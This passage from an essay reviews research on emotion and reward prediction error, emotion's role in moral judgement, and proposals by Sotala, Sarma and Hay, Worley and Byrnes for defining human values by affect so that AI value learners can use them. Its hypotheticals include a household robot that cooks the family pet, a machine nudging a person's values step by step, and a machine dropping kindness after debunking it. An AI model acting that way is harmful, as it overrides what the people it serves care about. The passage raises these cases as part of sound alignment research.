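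Suppose a player's weights are 4 points of happiness per pound for *EV* and 10 for *RPE*, and γ is 0.5. She takes a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing, which is worth £1 on average. If she wins, her happiness rises by 4 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 14 points. After the next round 7 of these points remain, and after another 3.5. With a 90% chance of winning, the gamble would have been worth £1.80 on average, and the same £2 would have added only 4 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 9.2 points.

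Rutledge's group found that this model fitted the ratings of 26 people in the laboratory and 18,420 who played on their phones. Happiness depended on whether people had recently done better than expected and hardly at all on how much they had won overall. *Temporal course of real-world emotion is more strongly linked to prediction error* (2020) applied a similar formula to feelings after exam grades and found that the gap between the grade and the expectation mattered more than the grade. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* makes the same claim about pleasant and unpleasant emotion in general. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* used a happiness model that includes a partner's prediction errors. One brain region responded more strongly to these errors when the volunteer, and not the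 partner, had made the choice that led to them.

This work ties feeling to prediction error more closely than Berridge's experiments on rats would suggest. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* adds that when Rutledge's group gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, prediction errors had a larger effect on their happiness. That is surprising if dopamine drives only wanting. But dopamine could affect happiness ratings without affecting lip-licking, because the ratings reflect a person's hopes and her sense of how the game is going, while lip-licking is a reaction to a taste. Whatever the explanation, happiness in this model reflects recent surprises and is not a value function, so a person can feel wonderful after a lucky win in a game that she knows is a bad bet.

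### Errors in predicted emotion

Rutledge's model predicts feelings from rewards. In *Emotion Prediction Errors Guide Socially Adaptive Behavior* (2021), Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall asked whether feelings also help predict choices once the rewards are known. They ran four experiments with 1,016 people in all, most of whom played the ultimatum game, in which a partner proposes how to split a sum of money. If the player accepts, both get their shares. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so she gives up money to punish the partner.

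In the first experiment, 364 people played 20 rounds for a dollar each. Every round had four steps:

1. The player predicted how much the partner would offer.
2. She marked how she expected to feel about that amount on a square grid. The horizontal axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and the vertical axis from low to high arousal.
3. She saw the offer, which ranged from 5 to 50 cents, and marked how she actually felt.
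4. She accepted or rejected it.

The researchers then calculated three prediction errors. If a player expected an offer of 35 cents and got 20, her reward error was −15 cents. Her valence error was how pleasant the offer felt minus how pleasant she had expected it to feel, and her arousal error was the same difference for arousal. To compare the three errors, the researchers put them on similar scales and entered them in one statistical model of the decision to reject the offer.

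People rejected more offers when they got less than they had expected, and also when they felt worse than they had expected. Feeling worse had the larger effect. One unit of unexpected displeasure multiplied the odds of rejection by nearly 7 (coefficient −1.92), while one unit of unexpectedly low reward multiplied them by 3 (−1.10). Higher arousal than expected had a smaller effect (0.53).

Feelings predict punishment better than money does, perhaps because they capture reactions that the amount of money doesn't. *How do emotions and reward guide social decisions?* gives the example of a job applicant whose future boss turns combative over the salary. The applicant may walk out because of how the conversation felt, whatever the money. Similarly, two players may both get 15 cents less than they expected, but only one of them takes it as an insult. They have the same reward error, but their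 valence errors can differ. A less interesting possibility is that people don't value every cent equally. The researchers tested this with models in which each extra cent counts for less, and the model with valence errors still did better. In a second experiment, they found no sign that asking about feelings had made players focus less on the money.

The timing of the questions is harder to discount. Players rated their feelings just before they decided, and someone already inclined to reject an offer may have felt worse about it for that reason. The two errors were also correlated within each person, at 0.80, though the researchers' checks suggested that the model could still separate them.

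The advantage of emotion didn't hold in every case. In the third experiment, 73 people played a game in which they could sometimes punish a partner for free. If a partner kept $9 and offered $1, a player might be able to cut the partner's share to $1 and still get $1 herself. Valence errors predicted these punishments, but no better than reward errors did. In the fourth experiment, people without signs of depression again relied more on valence errors, while the 146 people at risk of depression relied more on reward errors.

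*A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* used a neural network to infer emotions from positions on the same kind of grid. Rejection occurred more often with sadness, disappointment and disgust than with anger, the emotion people usually associate with punishment.

In *Prosocial emotions predict individual differences in economic decision-making during ultimatum game*, Kim, Bong and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 476 people and also asked players how much control they felt over their emotions. Valence errors again predicted decisions most strongly, this time decisions to accept (0.91), followed by reward errors (0.60) and errors about feeling in control (0.21). The stakes were very low, since each dollar in the game was worth one real cent.

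Individual players differed widely from these averages. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to group the players by how their emotions changed during the game. In one group of 115, valence errors predicted decisions (1.40) and reward errors did not. In another group of 112, only reward errors predicted decisions (0.89). The researchers formed the groups from the same data, so others would need to replicate the result, but it is evidence against assuming that everyone weighs money and feeling in the same way.

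### What counts as reward and emotion

If reward and emotion errors are different signals, the brain might process them differently. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025), in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, looked for such a difference using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, while people learned how their partners behaved. An early response to feedback, the feedback-related negativity, mostly tracked reward errors. A later response, the P3b, more consistently tracked emotion errors and was linked to what people chose next. Emotion errors were associated with choices mainly when people still knew little about a partner.

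In *Emotion and prediction errors*, a commentary on this study, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues point out that it defines reward and emotion narrowly. "Reward" means the money on offer, although all reward is arguably subjective. "Emotion" means two ratings on a grid, although every major theory of emotion includes more, such as appraisals or the urge to act. The experiments therefore compare an amount of money with a report of how it felt, not the brain's value signal with emotion. A feeling could predict choices better than the amount of money does just because it better measures what the money is worth to that person.

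The P3b may not reflect whether a feeling was good or bad, either. Vollberg and colleagues note that it followed the size of the valence error and not its direction, so a pleasant surprise had much the same effect as an unpleasant one. The same may also be true of the earlier response. In *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) found that what looked like a signal of good or bad in a timing task came from two overlapping responses to the size of the surprise.

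It is also unclear whether the *error* in predicted emotion matters. A valence error is the actual feeling minus the expected one, so it will predict choices if the actual feeling does. Vollberg and Cikara reanalysed the data from 2021 and found that how good or bad people felt after an offer predicted their response better than the emotion error did. In the EEG study, when the statistical model included both the feeling and the emotion error, only the feeling predicted behaviour, whereas for money both the amount and the error did. The feeling may already include the surprise, as we would expect from Rutledge's formula, which would make the two very hard to separate. Money also predicts behaviour better relative to feelings when expectations are left out. In the first experiment of 2021, the size of the offer predicted punishment better than the actual feeling did.

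Emotion errors also shrink differently from ordinary prediction errors. In *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025), people got better at predicting their feelings during a task only if they had been reporting them. Although emotion errors were often associated with people's choices, this improvement was not. This makes it less likely that people learn what to choose by correcting their emotional forecasts, as the monkeys' neurons seem to correct forecasts of juice.

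All of these ultimatum-game results are correlations, because nobody tried to change how the players felt. Brown (2026), in *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding*, came closer to doing so. While 56 people learned which of three options paid best, each option came with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. The pictures changed how closely the brain's electrical response followed the prediction error but had little effect on what people chose.

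## Emotion in moral judgement

A player who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may think it unfair, but she also has money at stake. People judge many acts that don't affect them, such as a stranger's theft or an emperor's cruelty. If emotions help produce those judgements, the causal claim holds for moral values as well as for choices.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Until the 1990s most psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning. Haidt (2001), in *The emotional dog and its rational tail*, argued that the judgement usually comes before the reasoning. In his social intuitionist model, someone who hears about an act evaluates it immediately and effortlessly, and this intuition produces her judgement. She then looks for reasons to support it, as a lawyer looks for arguments for a client. The model is social because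 her reasons, or just the news that she disapproves, can give other people new intuitions. Haidt allows that private reasoning sometimes overturns an intuition, but he thinks this is rare.

Haidt counts moral emotions among the intuitions, but an intuition needn't be an emotion. A fluent speaker knows at once that "she have left" is wrong and may feel nothing about it. So evidence that people judge quickly, or can't explain their judgements, doesn't by itself show that they judge by feeling.

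Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling abroad. They use contraception, nobody finds out and neither regrets it. When participants condemned the pair, an experimenter challenged each of their reasons. According to Stanley (2019), 20% said at first that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and only 32% said so after the challenges. Many of the others admitted that they had no reason but still thought it was wrong, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

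*Moral Dumbfounding* describes a follow-up in which half the participants did a distracting attention task at the same time. They were dumbfounded more often, but their judgements were the same. Haidt's model predicts this if reasoning only supplies the defence. We would also expect it if people already had reasons and the distraction made them harder to put into words.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that participants did have reasons. Many didn't believe the story's assurances that the incest would do no harm, and some thought incest was wrong even if it hurt nobody. Once the researchers excluded people who held either view, almost no dumbfounding remained. Participants may also have objected to the risk. Driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone, and an experimenter can't answer that kind of objection by repeating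 that nobody was hurt.

*Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (McHugh, 2018) defines dumbfounding as a failure to support a strongly held moral judgement with reasons. McHugh and his colleagues later argued, in reply to Royzman, that ticking a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that it produced the judgement. They tested whether people also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it to other cases. Few did, so dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter test. The test may be too strict, though, because people also apply their political and religious principles inconsistently, and we don't usually conclude that they lack those principles.

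Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when they had to justify a judgement about the person's character instead of the act. Perhaps some participants who said "that's wrong" were reacting to what sort of person would do it, but the experimenter was asking them to defend a judgement about the act.

### Greene's dual-process theory

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene gave reasoning a larger role than Haidt did. He started from two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless you pull a lever that diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can stop the train only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but people are much more willing to pull the lever than to push the man.

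Greene suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses a strong emotion, while the thought of pulling a lever does not. He developed this into a dual-process theory. In his theory, a fast emotional process tends to produce "deontological" judgements, which hold that an act is wrong whatever good it does. Slower, effortful reasoning tends to produce "utilitarian" judgements, which favour the best overall outcome.

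Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, re-examine the evidence for this theory. In 2001, Greene's group scanned people who were considering "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge and "impersonal" ones like the switch. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and other regions that researchers at the time linked to emotion, while the impersonal ones produced more in regions linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of personal harm, as if they first had to overcome a feeling. In a second study, in 2004, a region linked to abstract reasoning was more active when people approved of such harm in difficult cases, such as killing a crying baby to save a group of townspeople.

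The scans are weak evidence of emotion. The "emotional" regions belong to a network that is also active when people daydream or keep a detailed scene in mind, and the footbridge may be easier to picture than a railway siding. The 2001 comparison was also between kinds of dilemma, not between people who approved and people who refused. In the 2004 study, one of the "emotional" regions was more active when people gave the utilitarian answer.

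The timing evidence has held up less well. When other researchers removed a few dilemmas in which over 95% of participants rejected the harm, the extra delay in approving of personal harm disappeared. In another experiment, Greene's group had people watch for the digit 5 in a moving stream of numbers while they answered. This slowed their utilitarian answers but didn't make them less common. A later study of more than 1,400 people found that neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often they chose to sacrifice one person. In a different experiment, people answered immediately and then again after thinking. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of the pairs, and only 11% of the pairs changed from deontological to utilitarian. So roughly seven out of eight final utilitarian answers had been utilitarian from the start.

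In response, Greene shifted the theory's emphasis from personal and impersonal dilemmas to the two kinds of judgement, and to the personal dilemmas that people find hard. He and Amitai Shenhav also proposed a new role for the vmPFC. They asked people which option felt worse, which had better results, or which was more acceptable overall, and concluded that the vmPFC combines feelings and expected results into an overall judgement. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) discusses this role.

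Quinlan and Cohen complain that nobody could refute a theory that keeps changing like this. They also object to the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological". Someone may refuse to push the man because she doubts that he would stop a train, which is a utilitarian reason. Five professional philosophers reviewed a set of dilemmas based on Greene's and found that fewer than half offered a choice between utilitarian and deontological options. But it is odd to call the theory unfalsifiable while listing the predictions it has failed. Those failures are evidence against a race between a fast process and a slow one, but people could still refuse to push the man because the idea horrifies them, however long they take to answer.

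### Dilemmas and damage to the vmPFC

If horror at the act makes people refuse, then people who feel less of it should refuse less often. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They compared six patients who had damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain with twelve patients whose damage lay elsewhere and twelve healthy people. Everyone answered 50 questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Of these, 18 had nothing to do with morality, 11 involved impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 involved personal ones.

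The groups hardly differed on the non-moral questions or the impersonal dilemmas. They also agreed on eight of the personal dilemmas. All six vmPFC patients, for example, rejected abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it. In the other 13, a harmful act would save several people, and the vmPFC patients approved of it more often in every case. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients. If 40% of healthy people approved of smothering a baby to save a group, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 76% of vmPFC patients approved.

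Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in these difficult cases. Other evidence supports this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more at such dilemmas approve of the harm less often, and that vmPFC patients don't show this reaction before approving. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, were instead more aroused than other people and approved of the harm less often.

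Still, there were only six patients. The vmPFC also helps people compare options as well as generate emotion, so the damage may have left the patients unable to weigh a life against several others in the normal way. The eight dilemmas on which everyone agreed also limit the conclusion, because healthy people rated them as no less emotional than the other 13. The patients lacked the usual emotional response but still rejected abandoning the baby, perhaps because they remembered the rule against it.

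*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* offers an explanation for the patients' "utilitarian" answers, which is that harming someone with their own hands bothers them less. Anyone can see that five deaths are worse than one, so someone who doesn't recoil from the push has little reason left to refuse. This explanation is simpler than the one the word "utilitarian" suggests, that the patients cared more about the greater good. A clinician who interviewed them and drew on their families' reports rated five of the six as severely lacking in empathy and guilt, and it would be strange if these people had an unusually strong concern for everyone's welfare.

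Even this explanation doesn't cover everything these patients do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that vmPFC patients also reject unfair offers more often in the ultimatum game, which costs them money and looks like too much emotion rather than too little. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage blunts feelings for others, such as compassion and guilt, but leaves people short-tempered when provoked. That fits what families report, but if the same injury can reduce one emotion and release another, the explanation will be hard to test with answers to dilemmas alone.

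### Disgust and harsher judgements

Disgust offers a cleaner test of the causal claim than brain damage, which changes many things at once. An experimenter can induce disgust without presenting any wrongdoing. People usually get angry because they think someone has done something wrong, but a bad smell disgusts them whether or not they blame anyone for it.

Early experiments suggested that disgust makes moral judgements harsher. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". Participants judged the same misdeed more harshly if its description contained their word. Simone Schnall and her colleagues later found that people sitting near a foul-smelling spray also judged more harshly. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, the philosopher who identifies moral values with emotional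 dispositions, gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged acts such as shoplifting and taking bribes much more harshly than the others.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) then combined 50 experiments of this kind, many of them unpublished. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) repeated the bitter-drink experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people. The effect size *d* in the table is the difference between the groups' average judgements, measured in standard deviations. A positive *d* means that disgusted people judged more harshly.

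| Evidence | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Bitter drink in 2011, compared with water | 1.09 |
| Bitter drink in 2011, compared with punch | 1.22 |
| Landy and Goodwin, all 50 experiments | 0.11 |
| Landy and Goodwin, published experiments only | 0.17 |
| Landy and Goodwin, unpublished experiments only | 0.03 |
| Landy and Goodwin, published experiments corrected for missing results | −0.01 |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitter drink compared with water | about 0.10 |
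| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitter drink compared with punch | about −0.05 |

(The last two figures follow from the test statistics that Ghelfi and colleagues report.)

On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the new studies rated the acts at 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The bitter drink did disgust people, so a lack of disgust doesn't explain the small differences. Among people who hadn't guessed the purpose of the study, those who had the bitter drink were about 4.5 points harsher than those who had water, but those who had punch were just as harsh. If the difference is real, it probably comes from drinking something with a flavour rather than from disgust.

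People who are easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 between the two traits in data from over 72,000 people. Disgust may make people strict, or being strict may make people pay more attention to other people's filth. Landy and Goodwin suggest that conservative politics might lead to both traits. They also describe a study that compared feelings and reasons more directly. Participants read dilemmas in which an act of incest would prevent serious harm, and their beliefs about which option would do the least harm predicted their judgements better than the strength of their disgust or sympathy did.

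These failures remove what had looked like the best experimental evidence that emotion drives moral judgement. They do less damage to Prinz's theory than to his experiment. On his theory, disapproving of shoplifting means being disposed to feel anger and guilt about it. Disgust at a drink isn't about shoplifting, so the theory doesn't require it to affect how people judge shoplifting.

### Roskies on judgement without motivation

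The vmPFC patients have also played a part in the dispute about whether moral judgements move people by themselves. Motivational internalism says that, necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Internalism is useful to emotivists, who can explain the link by saying that moral judgements express feelings. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argued that the patients are living counterexamples:

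1. They make normal moral judgements and hold normal moral beliefs.
2. They have no inclination to act on them.
3. So someone can judge that she ought to do something and have no motivation to do it.

Michael Cholbi replied that the patients don't really have moral beliefs. On his view, they can reason about what would follow if an act were wrong without believing that it is. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that such reasoning can't explain what they say. Someone who accepts only "if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them" can't tell you whether selling people is wrong, but the patients can, and they give the usual answer.

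Roskies thinks the vmPFC connects moral thought to the brain systems for emotion and motivation. Damage to it cuts this connection but leaves moral beliefs in place, much as damage to the hippocampus stops people from forming new memories but spares many old ones. She adds that people who suffer vmPFC damage in early childhood never acquire normal moral concepts. If so, people may need emotion to learn morality but not to keep judging by what they have learned.

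Other critics, including Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, dispute the second premise. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the evidence doesn't show a complete lack of motivation. On her account, the patients form weaker judgements than other people when they decide what to do. These judgements motivate them a little, but less than their desire for some larger or more immediate reward. Her first point is a good one, because neither the patients' bad conduct nor their missing skin responses show that they had no motivation to act better. But her explanation will be true by definition unless the strength of a judgement can be measured separately from how much it motivates.

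If Roskies is right, the patients are a problem for Prinz's theory. They seem to have lost the disposition to feel guilt, so his theory implies that they no longer believe lying or stealing is wrong. He would have to treat their moral statements as reports of what other people think, as when an atheist calls a day "holy".

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths seem to offer another test of whether moral judgement depends on emotion. If it does, they should be bad at moral judgement, because clinicians have long described them as people who feel no guilt or concern for others. In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man who repeats the words for colours without knowing what he is missing.

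*Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2020) cites a review by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld of 23 studies with 4,376 people, which found only slight and unreliable differences between the moral judgements and values of psychopathic people and those of others. Larsen doesn't conclude that emotion is irrelevant, because diagnosed psychopaths do have emotions. They feel some fear, for example, though less than other people. If their emotions differ only in degree, he argues, we should expect their moral judgements to differ only in degree too, and the tests may be too crude to detect the difference. This is reasonable, but it makes psychopathy a poor test of sentimentalism, since we would expect only a small difference in judgement and finding none would prove little.

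Some writers keep Cleckley's view by denying that right answers are enough to show moral judgement. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* argues that psychopaths "can state moral rules, but they do not appreciate them" and use moral language to manipulate people or to fit in. That may be true of many of them. But if the only evidence that they don't appreciate a rule is that they feel nothing about it, the argument assumes that moral judgement requires feeling and so can't be used to prove it.

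### May's rationalist reading

The philosopher Joshua May argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that this literature supports rationalism more than sentimentalism. In his view, moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious. People who refuse to push the man off the footbridge are responding to the fact that the push would use him as a means and harm him directly, though they may not be able to say so. Many moral philosophers take these considerations seriously. May thinks emotions affect moral judgement mostly by helping or hindering this reasoning, for example by directing attention to a victim. Psychopaths also fit his account, because they are imprudent and slow to learn from punishment, so any trouble they have with morality could be a failure of reason.

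May also uses the evidence against people who want to discredit moral judgement as a whole. Influences that would discredit it, such as a nasty smell, have weak effects, and the strong influences, such as whether someone caused a harm on purpose, are usually ones that ought to matter.

The disgust experiments and the reanalyses of dumbfounding support May. The vmPFC patients are harder for him to explain, because they reason well in most tests but still give unusual answers to the difficult dilemmas. A sentimentalist can also ask where the premises of unconscious reasoning come from. To infer that pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a means, a person must already object to using people, and Hume would trace that objection to feeling. May can reply that people learn moral principles the way they learn other general truths. But Roskies's point about early brain damage suggests that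 children need emotion to learn them. The same damage also disrupts learning from reward and punishment more generally, so even those cases don't isolate emotion.

The evidence therefore supports a modest causal claim. Emotion often accompanies moral judgement and probably sways it when someone must consider harming one person to save others, while emotion from an unrelated source has little or no effect. The constitutive claim goes further, and better experiments of the same kind wouldn't establish it. Even if horror caused every refusal to push the man, the refusals could still express a belief that pushing him is wrong, just as fear can cause a true belief that a dog is dangerous. Normal judgements from people who feel nothing at the time wouldn't refute the constitutive claim either, because sentimentalists such as Prinz identify values with lasting dispositions to feel. To refute it,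 a critic would need to find someone who sincerely condemns cruelty for years and has no disposition to feel anything about it. The vmPFC patients are the closest known cases, but philosophers still disagree about whether these patients mean what they say.

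## Defining human values by affect

If a person's values consist in what she is disposed to feel, an AI system could learn them by studying her feelings. Several writers have tried to turn this idea into a definition of "human values" that engineers could use.

### Sotala's case against preferences

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, begins with the definition an economist might give, that a person's values are a ranking of outcomes by preference. Preferences in this sense specify what a person would choose, given her state and the state of the world, but not why. This suits economists, who can predict what people will buy without knowing their reasons. Sotala thinks the missing reasons make preferences a poor target for a machine that is supposed to act on people's values.

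One problem with inferring preferences from behavior is that people have inner conflicts. In a test called "Less Is More", a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that took pointing as a sign of preference would conclude that they want fewer treats. Preferences also don't show whether people enjoy what they choose. And nobody can use a black-box model of someone's preferences to predict how they will change, because its workings are hidden.

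Bare preferences also don't help with new cases. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Under that rule, a plane crossing the country would have trespassed countless times. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that landowners lost little from the change and that it made air travel possible. A machine that had learned only that people wanted ownership to extend upwards forever would have had to ground the planes. If it had learned that they wanted quiet and room to build, it could have inferred that a plane at 10,000 metres threatens neither.

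The airspace case shows that a machine needs to know people's reasons, but those reasons needn't be feelings. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from behaviour. A machine that knows a landowner wants quiet could infer, without any information about his emotions, that he would object to a noisy drone.

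Developers sometimes ask people to think about reasons and then discard those reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* gives the example of InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. The people who rated its answers considered whether each one was helpful, honest and harmless, but the training method reduced their judgements to a single reward signal.

### Concepts that carry affect

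Sotala argues for his own definition roughly as follows:

1. Animals can't observe their own lifetime success at reproducing, so they evolve innate rewards for things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as food.
2. To get these rewards in new surroundings, the brain learns a value function.
3. Situations rarely repeat exactly, so the brain groups those that lead to similar rewards under a single concept.
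4. The affect attached to a concept behaves as a stored estimate of value should. It influences choices, varies with circumstances and spreads to related concepts.
5. So human values are concepts that have acquired affect through their association with reward, and that people now care about for their own sake.

For the third step, he cites a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. The program formed similar internal representations of *Space Invaders* screens that looked different but were about equally promising, and dissimilar ones of screens that looked alike but differed in value. Emotions may help people group situations in the same way. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have little in common physically, but people appraise both as losses and feel sad.

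The fourth step rests on everyday cases as well as experiments. A familiar street can seem threatening to someone walking down it alone at night. A man who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion when someone might invite him to one. His fear spreads backwards from the snakes, much as value spreads from the cheese to the lamp in temporal-difference learning.

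These similarities make it plausible that affect carries information about value, but they don't show that the brain stores its value function as affect. People can also want things without liking them, so liking can't be all that guides their choices. Sotala acknowledges this but still bases his definition on liking, because wanting without liking looks to him more like a compulsion than a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about which of the brain's signals should define value, and nothing in reinforcement learning theory supports that judgement.

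### The learner Sotala sketches

A machine that used this definition would first find out what rewards a particular person, including physical pleasures and pains, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map her concepts and the affect each one carries, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would predict how much reward she would get from living with it, and so how she would come to value it.

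People's values often conflict, so the map may not give a consistent ranking. Sotala proposes that the machine predict how the person would resolve the conflict herself. In an example he borrows from Haidt, abortion feels wrong to someone while she thinks about the fetus and right while she thinks about the woman. She goes back and forth until one side feels right. The machine could simulate this process, or suggest considerations she has overlooked.

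The machine would also have to judge its own plans by her values, so it couldn't rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if she would object to that. This safeguard is the best part of the proposal, but it may not prevent gradual change. Sotala observes that the order in which someone thinks about dilemmas may affect the values she ends up with, and he would let the machine nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy if her existing values endorse the nudge. She might approve of each small nudge at the time and still end up with values she would have rejected at the start.

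Sotala admits that his framework is too vague to make new predictions. It leaves out the less emotional moral reasoning in theories like Greene's, and the brain may have several learning systems rather than the one he describes. The framework can represent an addict's wish to quit as negative affect about being a drug user, but it doesn't explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. Sotala suggests that separate parts of the mind may pursue short-term and long-term reward.

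### Emotional systems shared by mammals

A machine that learns values has to start with some assumptions about them. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose taking these from neuroscience. They divide human values into three components: values that all mammals share, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian component, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Better starting assumptions would let the machine learn from fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

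They illustrate the danger with a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that the family keeps its dog as a companion or as food. It then sees someone stroke the dog, which we can suppose is four times as likely if the dog is a companion. The odds that the dog is a companion are now 4 to 1. A robot that started with knowledge of what mammals are like might put those odds at 9 to 1 before seeing anything, and the same observation would raise them to 36 to 1. The robot that started at even odds would need three such observations to become that confident.

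The advantage depends on whether the starting assumptions are right, and constructionists such as Barrett would reject them. Even if Panksepp was right, the mammalian brain would not by itself explain why some people keep dogs as pets and others farm them for meat, since both groups have the same one. Sarma and Hay note that the line between pets and food can blur on a farm. Their proposal would help a machine less with values on which people differ than with what nearly everyone cares about.

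Another difficulty with tracing values to evolution comes from evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, people should doubt their values because they have them only as a result of what helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values were correct. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that these arguments imply drastic changes to human values and that a machine might accept the arguments. It might, for example, stop promoting kindness after tracing it to a mammalian circuit. That would be a mistake if the machine's task was to serve whatever people care about, since people care about kindness wherever it came from. But a machine that aimed at goodness would need an answer to the debunking arguments.

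### Valence as the source of values

Worley (2019), in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, uses "valence" to mean a signal by which the brain makes parts of itself do more or less of something. On his account, many control systems in the brain produce these signals, and what people call their values is the experience of adding them up. Carruthers had argued that valence represents value. Worley objects that this explains something simple by something more complicated, and he instead explains value in terms of valence.

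His model can be written in one line. Let *x* be the world as a person perceives it, let *v*₁ to *v*ₙ be the valence signals that her control systems produce in that state, and let *A* be whatever function the brain uses to combine them:

$$f(x) = A\big(v_1(x), \ldots, v_n(x)\big)$$

A person prefers one state to another if its *f* is higher, and a machine is aligned with that person if what it pursues agrees with this ranking. Worley hopes that neuroscientists will learn to measure valence, so that a machine wouldn't have to infer values from behaviour. He concedes that the model describes a person at one moment and leaves out both lasting and ideal values.

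One critic of Worley accepts that the brain plausibly rates most options in a common currency, but denies that this currency is what people value. A family may pay for everything in pounds, but a list of the amounts won't show whether it cares about piano lessons or gave in to a persistent salesman. When we say that someone values honesty, we describe a pattern in how she thinks, chooses and judges other people over many years. Valence may help produce that pattern without being the same thing.

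A commenter on Worley's essay adds that people don't try to maximise valence. Most of us would refuse a lifetime supply of heroin, although if we had grown up on it we would probably want more. The refusal is a real preference that our brains have learned with the help of valence, but someone still has to look at what we choose to discover it. Worley answers that a detailed model of the brain would at least let us interpret behaviour with fewer assumptions. That may be true, but we would still have to assume that the refusal matters more than the pleasure.

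The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes separates valence from values. In *Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023), valence is a score the brain gives to each thought, and it need not be a feeling of pleasure. If the thought "I'll get up" scores above zero, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If it scores below zero, another thought replaces it. A thought's score is roughly an average of its parts' scores, weighted according to what the person is paying attention to. Innate drives, such as those for food and other people's approval, supply the original scores, and learning spreads them to other thoughts.

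The brain also scores people's thoughts about their own desires, so someone may want a thing and dislike wanting it. Byrnes proposes to find out a person's values by asking her, and he expects her to name mostly things that she likes herself for wanting. When she says "I care about my family", her brain mainly scores the thought of saying so, including how it will sound, rather than the distant effort of caring for them. Her values in this sense may have little influence on what she does. Still, if she says she values being a good friend but is a bad one, she should feel guilty, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If she does none of these, Byrnes concludes that being a good friend wasn't one of her values.

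### Cold commitments and duties

Defining people's values by their affect can miss values they act on without feeling good about it. Suppose a man visits his estranged father in a nursing home every Sunday because he thinks a son should. He expects to be bored, he is bored, and he feels no pride on the way home. A system that inferred his values from his affect on Sundays would recommend that he stay at home.

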